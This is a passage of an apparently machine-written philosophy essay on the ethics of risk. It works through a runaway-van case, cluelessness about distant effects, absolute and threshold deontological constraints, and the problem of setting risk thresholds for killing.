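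Hanna distinguishes how large a harm is from how much it matters morally. If Batman was about to give Robin a fortune and changes his mind, Robin may lose more well-being than he would from a broken arm, but it doesn't follow that Batman had a stronger reason to give him the money than he would have had not to break his arm. Measuring the size of a harm also requires a view of what makes a life go well. De Villiers-Botha (2018), in *Harm*, argues that the counterfactual account only appears to be neutral on that question, as it is supposed to be.

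### When damage to property is harm to people

A car has no welfare, so strictly speaking nobody can harm it. Damage to it matters because of its effects on people. In *Needs, harms, and liberalism*, McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi (2025) hold that, roughly, harming a living thing takes either damage to its body or surroundings that impair its capacity to meet its needs. Denting a car does neither, but a fire that leaves a family without shelter in winter plausibly harms them, even if it burns nobody.

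Feinberg's account counts more things as harm. If a fire destroys a dream house the owner was building as a second home, it sets back one of his ulterior interests, even though he still has somewhere to sleep. McLeod and colleagues would probably not call that harm, since they deny that harms are the same as setbacks to interests. Feinberg would also count a purely financial loss that leaves someone without enough to live on.

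On either account, price is a poor guide to severity. The $40,000 car may be one of a thousand in an insured rental fleet, while the $2,000 stall may be its owner's only means of earning a living. Wrecking the stall could then be worse, even with nobody behind it. A driver with a second to react can't find this out, but an insurer or a city planner has time to.

The harm from wrecking the generator is less obvious. While the mains supply works, losing the generator costs money and causes some anxiety. But suppose ten patients depend on ventilators that would stop in a power cut, and there is a 1% chance of a power cut before anybody can bring in a replacement generator. The expected number of deaths is then 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, the same as for turning Right when *p* is one in ten, although one risk is a small chance of ten deaths and the other is a larger chance of one. Treating the generator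 only as property ignores the risk to the patients, which is the same mistake the driver made by seeing only canvas and fruit.

### Possibilities that nobody thought of

A driver who thinks there is a 1% chance of someone behind the stall is uncertain, while a driver who never thinks of the possibility is *unaware*. Being unaware is worse for her calculation because it leaves the possibility out entirely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways this can happen. People may lack the concepts needed to think of a possibility, as Neolithic people would have when trying to foresee their effects on the twenty-first century. The possibility may never have occurred to them, or they may have thought hard about it in the past and fail to recall it when it matters. The driver probably knows that stalls have stallholders but doesn't think of it.

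Her kind of failure has partial remedies. She can learn beforehand to ask what she can't see, and a checklist can prompt a surgeon to do the same. Nothing similar would have helped the Neolithic farmers. Even if they had left room for "something else", they couldn't have known how likely it was, or even whether it would be good or bad.

Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue that standards can still apply to people in this position, just as they apply to people with limited evidence. We would then judge the driver by how well she chose among the possibilities she was aware of. That seems a fair way to judge her choice, although we might still criticise her for not looking.

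### Cluelessness about distant effects

James Lenman argued in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) that we can foresee only a tiny part of the consequences of our actions. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman* sets out his reasoning. Actions that affect which people will exist typically have huge consequences that nobody can trace. Many of the most important actions do this, and a great many trivial ones help to cause other actions that do. If what we ought to do depends on all the consequences, it seems we have no idea what we ought to do.

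Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), shows how a small act can have far-reaching effects. Suppose she stops to help an old lady across the road. Both of them get home slightly later, and they delay or hurry other people on the pavement by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is born, and everything that child does is among the effects of helping the old lady.

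Greaves argues that such effects are more likely to spread than to fade, because each new person changes the lives of others. J. J. C. Smart had suggested that they fade like ripples on a pond. The good and bad effects cancel out only in part. In a series of equal steps, each as likely to go up as down, the average distance from the starting point grows with the square root of the number of steps. It is about 8 steps after 100 and about 80 after 10,000. Likewise, the total of the effects is likely to end up far from zero, and nobody can say whether it will be good or bad. Greaves concludes that we can never be much more than 50% confident that one act will *in fact* have better consequences than another.

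Unforeseeable effects prevent us from knowing which option is in fact best, but they needn't affect a ranking by expected value. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. If we give the two stories equal probability, they contribute nothing to the difference in expected value, and only the foreseeable effects remain. Greaves calls this *simple cluelessness* and thinks it is harmless.

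Lenman had already objected to this move because it relies on a *principle of indifference*, which gives equal probability to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. Applied without limits, the principle contradicts itself. Suppose you know only that someone will take a book with a single-coloured cover from a shelf. Dividing the possibilities into red and not red gives red a probability of one half, while dividing them into ten colours gives it one tenth. Greaves grants that the unlimited principle is false and that nobody yet knows exactly how to state the right version, but she points out that the statistics of medical trials depend on some version of it. Her reply seems good enough for the case of the old lady, where the paired stories do match.

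In *complex* cluelessness, we have some reason to think that the distant effects of one option would tend to be much better, a different kind of reason to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, which hands out bednets. Charity evaluators count the young children whose deaths the nets prevent. But preventing those deaths also changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. Because these arguments aren't symmetrical, no principle of indifference justifies treating them as equally strong.

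Some invented numbers show what this does to a ranking. Let the direct benefit of a donation be worth 1, and let its effect through population be worth either 3 or −3, with probability *q* of the bad result. Keeping the money scores 0. Then

EV(donate) = 1 + 3(1 − *q*) − 3*q* = 4 − 6*q*

which is above zero only if *q* is below two thirds. If the evidence tells us no more than that *q* lies between 0.4 and 0.8, the score lies between 1.6 and −0.8. Donating ranks above keeping the money on some reasonable estimates and below it on others.

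We could tell the donor to pick one value of *q*, and Greaves allows that this may be the correct response. If the donor keeps the whole range, she could follow a liberal rule that permits any option unless another beats it on *every* estimate, so she may donate or not. A strict rule forbids any option that another beats on even one estimate, so whatever she does is wrong. Greaves leans towards the view that there is no fact about which option is permissible. She thinks this best explains why such choices are uncomfortable, because someone who knew that two options were equally good would pick one without discomfort.

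Complex cluelessness creates a problem in the van case, because sparing the pedestrian also leaves one more person in the world. Arguments about population apply to the pedestrian's life as they do to the lives that bednets save, yet nobody thinks the driver should hesitate over them. Those who hold that killing the pedestrian is ruled out whatever the population effects can easily explain why. Anyone who ranks by consequences alone needs a reason to set these effects aside, and the symmetry argument isn't one. Greaves notes that choosing a job or deciding whether to have children has the same structure as the donation, but most people make such choices without paralysis. She leaves open whether donors worry too much or whether her diagnosis of their worry is mistaken.

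Consequentialism has other defenders. An Effective Altruism Forum post that shares Lenman's title, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, argues that what matters is a separate question from whether we can reliably track it. This protects the theory but doesn't help the driver decide. Burch-Brown's *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) is more practical. It argues on statistical grounds that we can know that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even if we can't trace the effects of any one act. Steering away from pedestrians seems to be one such pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that we learn which procedures work from feedback. Drivers get plenty of feedback about the next few seconds but, like everyone else, get little about the next few centuries.

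## Ruling out actions whatever their benefits

Suppose the driver can see behind the stall, so she knows what each option would do. She then makes the same choice whether she screens out the fatal options or weighs all the consequences. To find out whether severe harm should disqualify an action or only count heavily against it, we need a case in which killing someone would do a great deal of good.

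The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) uses a familiar example called Transplant. A surgeon has five patients who will die without new organs. He could save them all by transplanting the organs of a sixth, healthy patient, but this would kill the sixth. Whether or not he operates, there are no other important consequences, so nobody finds out or loses faith in hospitals. Someone who judges only by consequences must conclude that the surgeon should operate, and most people find that appalling.

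People who think he must refrain usually believe in a *constraint*, a moral rule that forbids a kind of action even when doing it would bring about more good. Philosophers call theories with constraints *deontological*. An *absolute* constraint forbids the action no matter how much good is at stake.

### Screens on actions and screens on consequences

"Do not kill" screens options by the kind of action they involve, while "choose no option in which somebody dies" screens them by their consequences. In Transplant, the first rule excludes operating but allows refraining. The second excludes both, because somebody dies either way, so the surgeon needs some other way to decide.

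A more usable screen on consequences would rule out any option in which more people die than necessary. It would rule out refraining and allow operating, the opposite of "do not kill". Rawling's *Deontology* describes the consequentialist attitude to killing similarly. On this view, if the intentional killing of innocent people is bad, there should be as little of it as possible, and a person may have to kill someone to keep the number of killings down.

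The two screens can also disagree when nobody kills anyone. Imagine a driver with working brakes who passes a man bleeding at the roadside. If she stops, she will lose a $40,000 contract, and if she drives on, he will die. "Do not kill" permits both options, since driving on isn't killing, but a screen on deaths rules out driving on. If a bar on killing is her only screen, she will stop only if she ranks stopping above driving on.

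### What counts as killing

To apply a constraint, we need to know which actions it covers. Deontologists have mostly used two distinctions to decide this, both with a long history in Catholic moral theology.

Some deontologists distinguish between doing harm and allowing it. Someone who holds a baby's head under water kills it, while someone who walks past a baby lying face down in a puddle fails to save it. Both are terrible, but only the first breaks a constraint against killing. These deontologists also describe other ways to be involved in a death without, in their sense, causing it. They think a doctor may disconnect equipment that she connected herself, if another patient could have used it. If terrorists threaten a man's family, he may drive the terrorists to the place where they will shoot a policeman, but he may not shoot the policeman himself. A climber may cut the rope when a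 falling companion is about to drag him down, because the companion would die anyway.

In Trolley, the most discussed example, a runaway trolley will kill five trapped workers unless someone switches it to a siding, where it will kill one. Most people think switching it is permissible, and one explanation is that the person at the switch only redirects an existing threat.

The other distinction is between intending harm and foreseeing it. Under the *doctrine of double effect*, a person may never intend an evil such as the death of an innocent, whether as an end or as a means, but may sometimes cause it as a side effect. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, gives the example of a military pilot who may bomb a military target though he expects civilians to die, but may not bomb the civilians to end the war sooner, even if the same number would die.

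A third approach, which focuses on the victim, forbids *using* a person's body, labour or talents without consent. The surgeon uses the healthy patient, since he couldn't save the five without her organs. The person at the switch doesn't use the worker on the siding, because the five would also survive if the siding were empty.

These tests often agree, but not always. Suppose the siding loops back to the main track, so that the trolley would reach the five from the other side if the one worker's body didn't stop it. Turning the trolley now uses him, so it's forbidden under the third approach, but it's still a redirection. Or suppose the siding is an ordinary one, but the person at the switch hates the worker and turns the trolley to kill him, knowing this will also save the five. Someone who applies the test of intention must condemn this, while someone who asks only whether the worker was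 used can allow it and still think badly of the person who did it.

In the van case, it isn't obvious that "do not kill" rules out even Straight. The driver didn't choose for the brakes to fail, and if she holds the wheel still, one could argue, pedantically, that she only fails to steer the van away from the pedestrian. The obvious reply is that she's driving the van, so she kills whomever it hits. But if the pedantic argument is right, the rule against killing doesn't apply, and Straight is ruled out only if she has a duty to save the pedestrian at a cost of $40,000 to the owner.

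Critics think these distinctions are too slight to matter so much. They say letting someone die when you could easily save them is as bad as killing, or that there is no clear difference between intending a death and being certain it will follow. The legal scholar Leo Katz points out that people can also exploit the distinctions. The surgeon might claim he intended only to remove some organs and merely foresaw that the patient would die without them.

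Absolutists can't easily give up the distinctions, though. If failing to save somebody counted as killing, a person who could throw her only rope either to one drowning swimmer or to two others would break an absolute constraint against killing whatever she did. When constraints forbid only doing or intending certain things, people can usually obey all of them at once by refraining from those things.

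### How a bar differs from a heavy weight

Suppose an agent believes in no constraints but counts each killing she commits as 1,000 deaths that she fails to prevent. If killing one person would save *n* others, then

value of killing = −1,000

value of refraining = −*n*

She refrains from killing when *n* is below 1,000, is indifferent at 1,000, and kills above that. If she were the surgeon, she would leave the healthy patient alone, as an absolutist would. She would also act like an absolutist in nearly every other situation anyone faces. A larger finite weight would only move the point at which she kills, whereas an absolute bar would remove it.

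The extra weight has to apply only to her own killings. If she counted every killing as 1,000 deaths, whoever committed it, she would kill one person to stop a murderer from killing two, because −1,000 is better than −2,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Robert Nozick's phrase "utilitarianism of rights" for theories that add up everybody's violations in this way. Even a total of her own killings may not capture the constraint, since she might be able to kill one person today to keep herself from killing two next week. On most deontological views this is still forbidden, because the constraint applies to the act she is choosing now, whatever it does to her total.

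An absolute bar can also take the form of *lexical priority*. The agent first compares options by whether they violate the constraint, and looks at other considerations only to break ties. Huemer treats absolutist theories as one kind of lexical view, on which some reason outweighs any amount of some good. When every option involves killing, a lexical ranking can still rank one killing as better than two, which a simple screen cannot do. With either a screen or a lexical ranking, an absolutist also needs a rule for actions that only might kill someone, and such a rule is hard to find.

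### Nozick and the separateness of persons

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick argued that other people's rights are *side constraints*, which limit how we may pursue our goals. Minimizing violations of those rights isn't itself one of the goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* illustrates this with a case in which A can prevent W from murdering X, Y and Z only by killing B. Nozick holds that A may not kill B. If the reason for not murdering people were to reduce the number of murders, A ought to kill B.

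Nozick, like John Rawls before him, argued that society can't treat a loss to one member the way a person treats a loss to himself. We go to the dentist because a little pain now prevents more pain later, and a utilitarian may think that society can likewise accept a loss to one member for the sake of a larger gain to others. Nozick replied that the person at the dentist benefits from his own pain, but B gets nothing in return for his death. Society is made up of different people who have one life each, so no single being bears the loss and enjoys the gain.

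Thomas Nagel answered in *Reading Nozick* (1981) that nobody needs to believe in such a being. It's enough to think, as most people do, that harm to ten people is worse than similar harm to one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly argues that a utilitarian can start from the idea that it's rational to minimise harm wherever it falls, and treat the dentist's patient as the special case in which only one person is involved. To resist this, Nozick has to insist that a person's gains can make up only for that same person's losses.

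If nothing X, Y and Z gain can make up for B's loss, then B has no duty to sacrifice himself for the total, and A can't appeal to the total to justify killing him. But it doesn't yet follow that A would *wrong* B by killing him. Nozick thought it does, because using B as a means fails to respect him as a separate person. According to the encyclopedia entry, his material for this step is suggestive rather than compelling. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) argues that he slides from "to some extent" to "entirely". If the separateness of persons matters to some extent, that supports giving B's life a good deal of weight, but an absolute bar on killing him needs a further argument. In a footnote, Nozick left open whether constraints hold when keeping them would lead to a moral catastrophe.

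In his book's chapter on risk and compensation, Nozick assumes that a person may sometimes infringe another's rights without consent if she compensates him fully. The driver could then wreck a stranger's parked car as long as somebody pays for it, but she couldn't kill the pedestrian, because no payment can make it up to him. So killing is ruled out and property damage isn't, even though the rule doesn't state that lives are worth more than cars. Unfortunately, Nozick later returns to a stricter view, on which others may not interfere with an owner's control of his property even if they pay. On that view, Left breaks a constraint too.

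### Kant and Anscombe

Immanuel Kant held that we must never treat a person merely as a means. A surgeon who kills a healthy patient to give her organs to five others treats her this way, however many people need the organs. The five matter as much as she does, but the surgeon doesn't use any of them if he refuses to operate. Kant was willing to take such duties very far, and he endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish".

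Absolutists differ over which actions they rule out. According to Huemer, Kant thought one must always keep one's promises, no matter how much good might come of breaking them, while Elizabeth Anscombe thought it is always wrong to knowingly punish someone for a crime he did not commit. Anscombe's constraint is easier to follow when the facts are certain. A judge can always avoid punishing people he knows to be innocent, but someone who has carelessly promised to be in two places at noon will break a promise whatever he does. Kant said that a conflict of duties is inconceivable, but this is hard to believe when promises can conflict in this way.

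Anscombe also held that a truly moral person would not even consider breaking such a norm to avert a disaster. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a peculiar statement of Kant's position by someone impatient with the question. That seems a little unfair, since there are reasons not to even think of violent options. But a judge who has already realised that hanging an innocent man would stop a deadly riot can't follow the advice not to think of it. He needs a reason not to do it, and Kant at least offers one.

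### Fixed bars for fallible people

A consequentialist can also recommend fixed prohibitions, because people make mistakes when they calculate outcomes. Hooker's rules against attacking people and stealing rest on this idea, and R. M. Hare developed its best-known version. Hare distinguished two levels of moral thinking. At the *critical* level, we work out which principles would have the best results for people with our limits and biases. At the *intuitive* level, where we make most decisions, we follow those principles firmly instead of checking whether each case is an exception.

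Some invented numbers show how a rule can do better than the people it restrains. Imagine that a hundred people each become convinced that killing one person would save five, and that only ten of them are right. In the other ninety cases the killing would save nobody. If all hundred act, they kill 100 people and save 50. If all of them keep to a fixed bar, nobody kills anyone and 50 people die who could have lived. The bar halves the number of deaths. More generally, if killing would save *n* people when the conviction is true, and a fraction *r* of such convictions are true, acting on them saves more lives than it takes only if

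*r* > 1/*n*

which for *n* = 5 means more than one in five.

The same calculation weakens the case for a ban without exceptions. When a million lives are at stake, killing one person to save them does better on average even if only one in 100,000 people who believe it is necessary is right, since that still saves ten people for each one killed. So the argument supports a ban on killing to save five people more strongly than a ban on killing to save a million, unless people are much less reliable when judging catastrophes. They may well be, because people who believe they must kill someone to save the world are hardly ever right.

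Critics doubt that this position is stable. If a person knows that breaking the rule would do more good on this occasion, following it looks like worshipping rules for their own sake. If she may break it whenever she knows this, she is back to judging each act by its consequences. And if the plan is to teach people the rule without the reason for it, so that they won't look for exceptions, the theory depends on keeping that reason secret.

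The complaint about rule worship has little force against someone who can't tell whether she is one of the ten or one of the ninety. It has more force in Transplant, where the surgeon knows that he is right. Defenders of the indirect view usually answer that no real surgeon is in that position, and that our horror at the case comes from a habit that is good to have in real hospitals. That may explain the horror, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the indirect view still can't adequately explain why the surgeon wrongs his healthy patient in particular, who seems to have a complaint of her own beyond the fact that a rule was broken.

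### One killing that would prevent several

If killing is so bad, three killings seem worse than one. Yet anyone who tells A not to kill B, when killing B would prevent the murders of X, Y and Z, accepts three murders to avoid one killing. Philosophers call this the *paradox of deontology*. It remains even if all the killings are equally deliberate and all the victims equally innocent.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Nozick, the paradox depends on two assumptions: that killing is wrong because its results are bad, and that we can add up the badness of several killings. Someone who rejects either assumption can avoid the contradiction.

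If a wrong to X and a wrong to Y don't add up to a larger wrong because nobody suffers both, the same reasoning suggests that five deaths are no worse than one. We would then have no reason to turn a runaway trolley away from five workers towards one, or to avoid turning it away from one towards five. Few deontologists accept these conclusions.

Most reject the first assumption instead. They hold that A has a duty not to kill people, rather than a duty to minimize the number of killings people commit. Such *agent-relative* duties aren't strange in themselves. Most of us think a parent should look after her own child even if she could do more good for several other children by neglecting her own. Critics reply that in A's case the attitude looks self-absorbed, since A avoids killing anyone himself while three people die.

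Nozick answers by considering B rather than A. If A may kill B whenever this would prevent more killings, then B is available for others to use, and so is everyone else, including X, Y and Z. Forbidding the killing gives all of them a higher status, though it doesn't keep all of them alive. But a person who didn't know which of the four she would be would have a three-in-four chance of living if A may kill, and a one-in-four chance if he may not. John Harsanyi used similar reasoning to argue that the parties to a social contract would choose utilitarianism. A deontologist can answer that even if B would have accepted those odds, he didn't actually do so, and so hasn't consented to being killed.

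Joseph Raz's idea of exclusionary reasons offers another solution. If the norm against killing is a reason for A not to act on the number of murders he could prevent, that number can't outweigh the norm, however large. But we still need to know why the norm excludes it. A norm against telling small lies presumably doesn't exclude preventing a hundred murders as a reason to lie, and it isn't clear what makes killing different, other than how bad it is.

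None of these replies is decisive, but they show that a person can consistently believe in constraints, as long as she doesn't base them on the idea that it is bad for there to be a lot of killing in the world.

In the debate about the death penalty, Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule argued that if executions deter enough murders, capital punishment may be morally required. Steiker, in *No, Capital Punishment Is Not Morally Required*, considers the deterrence studies highly suspect, but argues that the conclusion wouldn't follow even if they were right. An execution is a purposeful killing and, in her view, an unjustified punishment. The murders a government fails to deter are not killings by the government, even though it has special duties to protect its citizens.

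### When constraints give way to catastrophe

Johnson (2019), in *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)*, compares the surgeon in the Transplant case with Janik, who discovers that nuclear devices are about to kill everyone from Washington to Boston. Janik can stop them only by reaching a detonator inside an innocent bystander, and doing so will kill her. Many people who are sure the surgeon must not kill think Janik may kill the bystander.

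Michael Moore defended this combination of views in 1989 and called himself a "threshold deontologist". Alexander explains Moore's position and then argues against it in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000). In Moore's view, a person may not kill or torture an innocent person to save two or three others, even though doing so would have better consequences. But if enough people are in danger, the act becomes permissible or even obligatory.

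The threshold may be the same for every constraint, or it may depend on how serious the wrong is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that it should take less to justify stepping on a snail than stepping on a baby. A *sliding* threshold like this fits how people treat property. We normally may not smash a stranger's car window, but saving one child is more than enough reason to do it. It isn't nearly enough reason to kill a bystander.

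A threshold resembles a heavy weight against killing, since under both the agent should refrain from killing to save a few people but should kill to save many. The two differ once the threshold is passed, if only consequences count from there on. Suppose that killing one person would save 1,001, which is enough to pass the threshold, and that killing a second would save two more. The agent should then kill the second person under the threshold, but not under the heavy weight.

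| Choice | Absolute bar | Each killing counts as 1,000 deaths | Threshold of 1,000, then only consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill one to save five | Refrain | Refrain | Refrain |
| Kill one to save 1,001 | Refrain | Kill | Kill |
| Then kill another to save two more | Refrain | Refrain | Kill |

The result in the last cell is hard to accept, since the second victim would die for a gain that could never have justified killing her on its own. A threshold deontologist can avoid this result by also giving killings extra weight above the threshold. But then her view is close to the heavy-weight view, and the encyclopedia entry suggests that sliding thresholds may give exactly the same verdicts as a consequentialism that puts extra weight on what the agent herself does.

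Deontologists have tried other responses to catastrophes. Bernard Williams thought that such situations are beyond morality and that people in them just do what they have to. Others say that Janik acts wrongly but deserves praise for it, or that morality forbids the killing while reason, all things considered, requires it. None of these views is much help to Janik, who wants to know what to do. The real choice seems to be between accepting a threshold and refusing, as Kant would, to kill the bystander.

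### Is any threshold arbitrary?

Someone who puts the threshold at 1,000 lives has to explain why it isn't 900 or 2,000. Ellis, in *Deontology and the Arbitrary*, illustrates this problem with a series of cases in which terrorists will kill their hostages unless you murder someone. The number of hostages goes up from one to 400. A threshold deontologist thinks the murder is wrong when there is one hostage and right when there are 400, so it seems there must be some number at which it becomes right. But nobody can give a good reason for any particular number, and the line between right and wrong surely can't be arbitrary.

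Ellis rejects the obvious answers about where the cutoff lies. Ten deaths are far worse than two, but that doesn't make ten the cutoff. Appealing to a wise person's judgement doesn't help either, unless there is something for her to judge. Perhaps there is an exact number that we can't know, but Ellis finds it bizarre to suppose that some undiscovered fact makes 27 deaths the cutoff.

His explanation is that the wrong and the benefits aren't measured in the same terms. On a deontological view, murder is wrong in itself and not because of its consequences, so it's unclear how any quantity of consequences could outweigh the wrong. Speed limits, by contrast, exist to protect people from death and injury. When a driver exceeds the limit to get someone with a heart attack to hospital, the trip serves the same purpose, so we know how to argue about whether it justifies speeding, even though nobody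 can say exactly how urgent it must be.

This contrast matters for a popular reply, that thresholds are merely vague, just as heaps exist although nobody knows how many grains make one. The reply answers the demand for an exact number, but it doesn't explain why the vague region should lie around a thousand lives rather than around ten or a million.

Alexander also raised a practical difficulty. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 lives, and killing one innocent person would save 999 people in danger. The agent must let the 999 die. But if she pulls one more person into danger, the number reaches 1,000, and she may kill the innocent person to save the others. A threshold deontologist could forbid people to create emergencies that would release them from a constraint, but it would still be odd that endangering another person makes the rescue permissible.

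Moore, in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), replies to the charge that thresholds are foreign to deontology by arguing that the most stringent obligation takes precedence both below the threshold and above it. A duty not to kill is more stringent than a duty to save five people, but the duty to save becomes more stringent as the number grows, and eventually it outweighs the duty not to kill. This answers the charge, because one principle covers every case, but it doesn't answer Ellis, who would ask how we compare the stringency of the two duties. Consequentialists have a similar problem in saying how many broken legs are as bad as a death, though they at least agree that both are losses of well-being.

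Alexander's other charge is that once the threshold is reached, people like the bystander become expendable resources. Johnson responds with Judith Jarvis Thomson's distinction between *infringing* a constraint, which is acting against it, and *violating* it, which is doing so impermissibly. Janik infringes the constraint without violating it, and Johnson thinks the way he ought to feel shows that it still applies. She imagines him facing a bomb that will kill 10,001 people and compares him with Claudia, a rich entrepreneur who saves 10,000 people by giving away a million dollars. Each saves a net 10,000 lives. We would admire Claudia for acting with excitement and pride, but we would worry about Janik if he did. He should be reluctant, and afterwards he should mourn the bystander and perhaps try to make amends. Johnson calls the fitting emotion *tragic-remorse*, a term from Stephen de Wijze.

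That is a convincing description of a decent person in Janik's position. It's weaker as evidence for constraints, because a consequentialist can also want people to feel terrible about killing, if only so that they don't get used to it. It also doesn't establish how many lives are enough.

Someone who accepts a rule against killing for Hare's reasons can more easily say when to override it. She thinks the rule exists to save lives, as speed limits do, so she can ask how often people are right when they claim that a killing is necessary, and how many lives it would save. Her answer will be rough, but she knows what evidence would change it. Moore and Johnson can't reason this way, because they don't think the bystander's claim against Janik exists to save lives.

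## Ruling out actions that only risk severe harm

A driver who accepts an absolute constraint against killing will not turn Right if she knows that somebody is behind the stall. If she knows that nobody is there, she can wreck the stall instead of the $40,000 car. In the van case she doesn't know whether anyone is there, and it isn't obvious how she should treat an act that will probably kill nobody.

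The same difficulty comes up in ordinary life. Driving a friend to the airport might kill a pedestrian, but most of us think it's fine to do it anyway. Anyone who holds that no benefit could justify killing has to explain how a lift to the airport can justify a small chance of it.

### Any risk, only certainty, or a threshold

Huemer argues that an absolutist can answer in three ways, and that each is bad.

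If she refused every act that had any chance of breaking the constraint, she would have to refuse almost everything, because almost every act has some chance of breaking almost any constraint. If keeping promises is an absolute duty, for example, whatever she does might break a promise she has forgotten making, so everything she could do is wrong under this rule. A ban on any risk of killing is nearly as strict, and Shelly Kagan pictured people who lived by it huddling in a corner, afraid to breathe too loudly.

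She could instead apply the constraint only when she is certain that an act would break it. Then the constraint would rarely apply, because hardly anything is certain. The driver could even go Straight, since the pedestrian might jump clear.

That leaves a *risk threshold*, a probability *t* between 0 and 1 above which no benefit can justify the act and below which a large enough benefit can. This is much closer to how people think about driving and surgery, but the number is hard to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks why the limit should be 0.1% and not 0.2% or 0.01%. Ellis's complaint about the number of lives at which a constraint can be overridden applies here too. A more serious problem arises whatever the value of *t*.

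### The two skiers

Frank Jackson and Michael Smith published the standard example in 2006. Two skiers are coming down a mountain by different paths, and each will set off an avalanche that kills a different group of ten people. A marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. He believes he may kill a skier who is doing this on purpose but must never kill one who doesn't know about the danger. He can't tell which kind of skier either one is, and each has an independent probability *p* of being innocent.

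If he shoots both, the probability that he kills at least one innocent person is

1 − (1 − *p*)² = 2*p* − *p*²

Suppose *t* is 10% and *p* is 6%. The risk of each shot is below the threshold, so he may shoot the first skier and he may shoot the second. But the combined risk is 2 × 0.06 − 0.06² = 0.1164, which is above the threshold, so he may not shoot both.

Huemer thinks this conflicts with a principle he calls Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong: if it is right to do A whether or not you do B, and right to do B whether or not you do A, then it is right to do both. A bomb disposal officer might be able to defuse a bomb by cutting either the red wire or the blue one, but set it off by cutting both. This isn't a counterexample to the principle, because cutting either wire is right only if she doesn't cut the other. By contrast, shooting one skier has no effect on what happens if he shoots the other.

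An absolutist could say that the marksman should judge each shot separately. But suppose he has one bullet left and can kill both skiers with it. That single shot carries a risk of 11.64%, so it is forbidden, although he would be allowed to kill the same two people with two bullets. It's hard to believe that the number of bullets matters.

Or she could accept that the shots aren't morally independent and say that the first uses up most of the risk he is allowed. Huemer shows that this answer causes trouble in criminal trials, even if it sounds reasonable for two skiers. Suppose that punishing an innocent person is absolutely forbidden above a 10% risk, and that courts convict only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of that, or 1 in 10,000. If every convict has exactly that chance of being innocent, the chance that at least one is innocent passes 10% at the 1,054th conviction. After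 that, the courts would have to stop convicting people or demand ever more certainty.

Counting only the risks each person has taken herself doesn't help much. One jury could then convict when it was 95% sure of guilt, while another would need to be 99% sure because it had already convicted somebody who had a 4% chance of being innocent. Jurors on the same jury might need different standards, depending on how often they had served.

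### Counting the risk to each person

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied to Jackson and Smith in 2008 that the threshold applies to each possible victim separately. On this view, the marksman mustn't expose any one person to a risk above *t* of having his rights violated, but there is no limit on the chance that he will wrong at least one person. Each skier faces a risk of 6%, so the marksman may shoot both, with one bullet or with two. Courts can stay open too, because a careful system exposes each defendant to only a small risk, however many defendants there are.

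The reply suits people who believe in constraints for Nozick's reasons, since they already doubt that wrongs to different people add up. But the same problem arises when the risks fall on one person. If two acts each carry a 6% chance of violating the same man's rights, each act is allowed but doing both is not. Huemer concedes that such cases are rarer, and this is not his main objection.

He sets *t* at 10% and imagines a soldier, Joe, fighting a just war. Joe can end the war in any of three ways, and each would save many times more lives than it took. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian. He can bomb a building that holds 500 people, with a 10% chance that all of them are innocent civilians and a 90% chance that all are soldiers. Or he can let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile, killing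 a million civilians.

Shooting the brother is clearly the least bad of these, but it is the only one Joe may not do under the per-person rule. It exposes one man to a 10.1% risk, while nobody in the ten cities faces a risk above 10%. A defender of the rule could protect the cities by also limiting the total number of expected victims, but that brings back the problem with trials. I don't see how she can avoid that problem and still protect the cities.

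Absolutists who accept double effect can avoid the problem in another way, because they forbid only *intended* harm. A bomber pilot can't be sure that he will kill no civilians, but perhaps he can be sure that he doesn't intend to. If so, he can fly without violating a zero-risk ban. But the ban would also allow the driver to turn Right even if *p* were 99%, since she doesn't intend to hit anyone, so some other principle would have to rule that out.

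Huemer objects that people, like the marksman, also intend harm to those who may or may not be innocent. Suppose a pilot bombs a city to frighten the enemy into surrender. He admits he meant to kill the inhabitants but says he never intended to kill *innocent* people, because his plan would have worked just as well if they had all been soldiers. Nobody who believes in double effect accepts this excuse. The natural answer is that he had good reason to think they were innocent, but then we have to ask how probable their innocence must be before the bombing is forbidden.

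### Infinite and lexical values

Other philosophers have tried to build the constraint into the values, so that an agent can follow a formula instead of a separate rule about risk.

The simplest way to rule out killing is to treat it as infinitely bad. This works when an action is certain to kill, because no finite benefit can make up for an infinite loss. But an infinite loss multiplied by any positive probability is still infinite. Martin Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, gives the example of a doctor who has three drugs for a fatal disease. All of them cure it, but one has a 20% chance of killing the patient, another has a 1% chance and the third has almost none. She should obviously use the third. If death is infinitely bad, however, all three have an expected value of minus infinity, and she may use any of them. Similarly, if there were a one-in-a-billion chance that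 someone was asleep in the parked car, the driver's three options, Left, Right and Straight, would be tied.

Lexical priority avoids this by scoring each outcome with a pair of numbers, one for deaths and a second, which only breaks ties, for everything else. In the van case, with losses in dollars,

Left = (0, −40,000)

Right = (−*p*, −2,000)

The doctor's drugs are now ranked correctly, because −0.01 is better than −0.2. But the driver must turn Left however small *p* is and however expensive the car is. People who follow this rule can't do much. In Smith's example, a friend is getting a headache and you could drive to the pharmacy for painkillers. The drive has a tiny chance of killing someone. If we assume that staying at home has none, you must stay at home, even if a million friends have headaches.

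### Ignoring small probabilities

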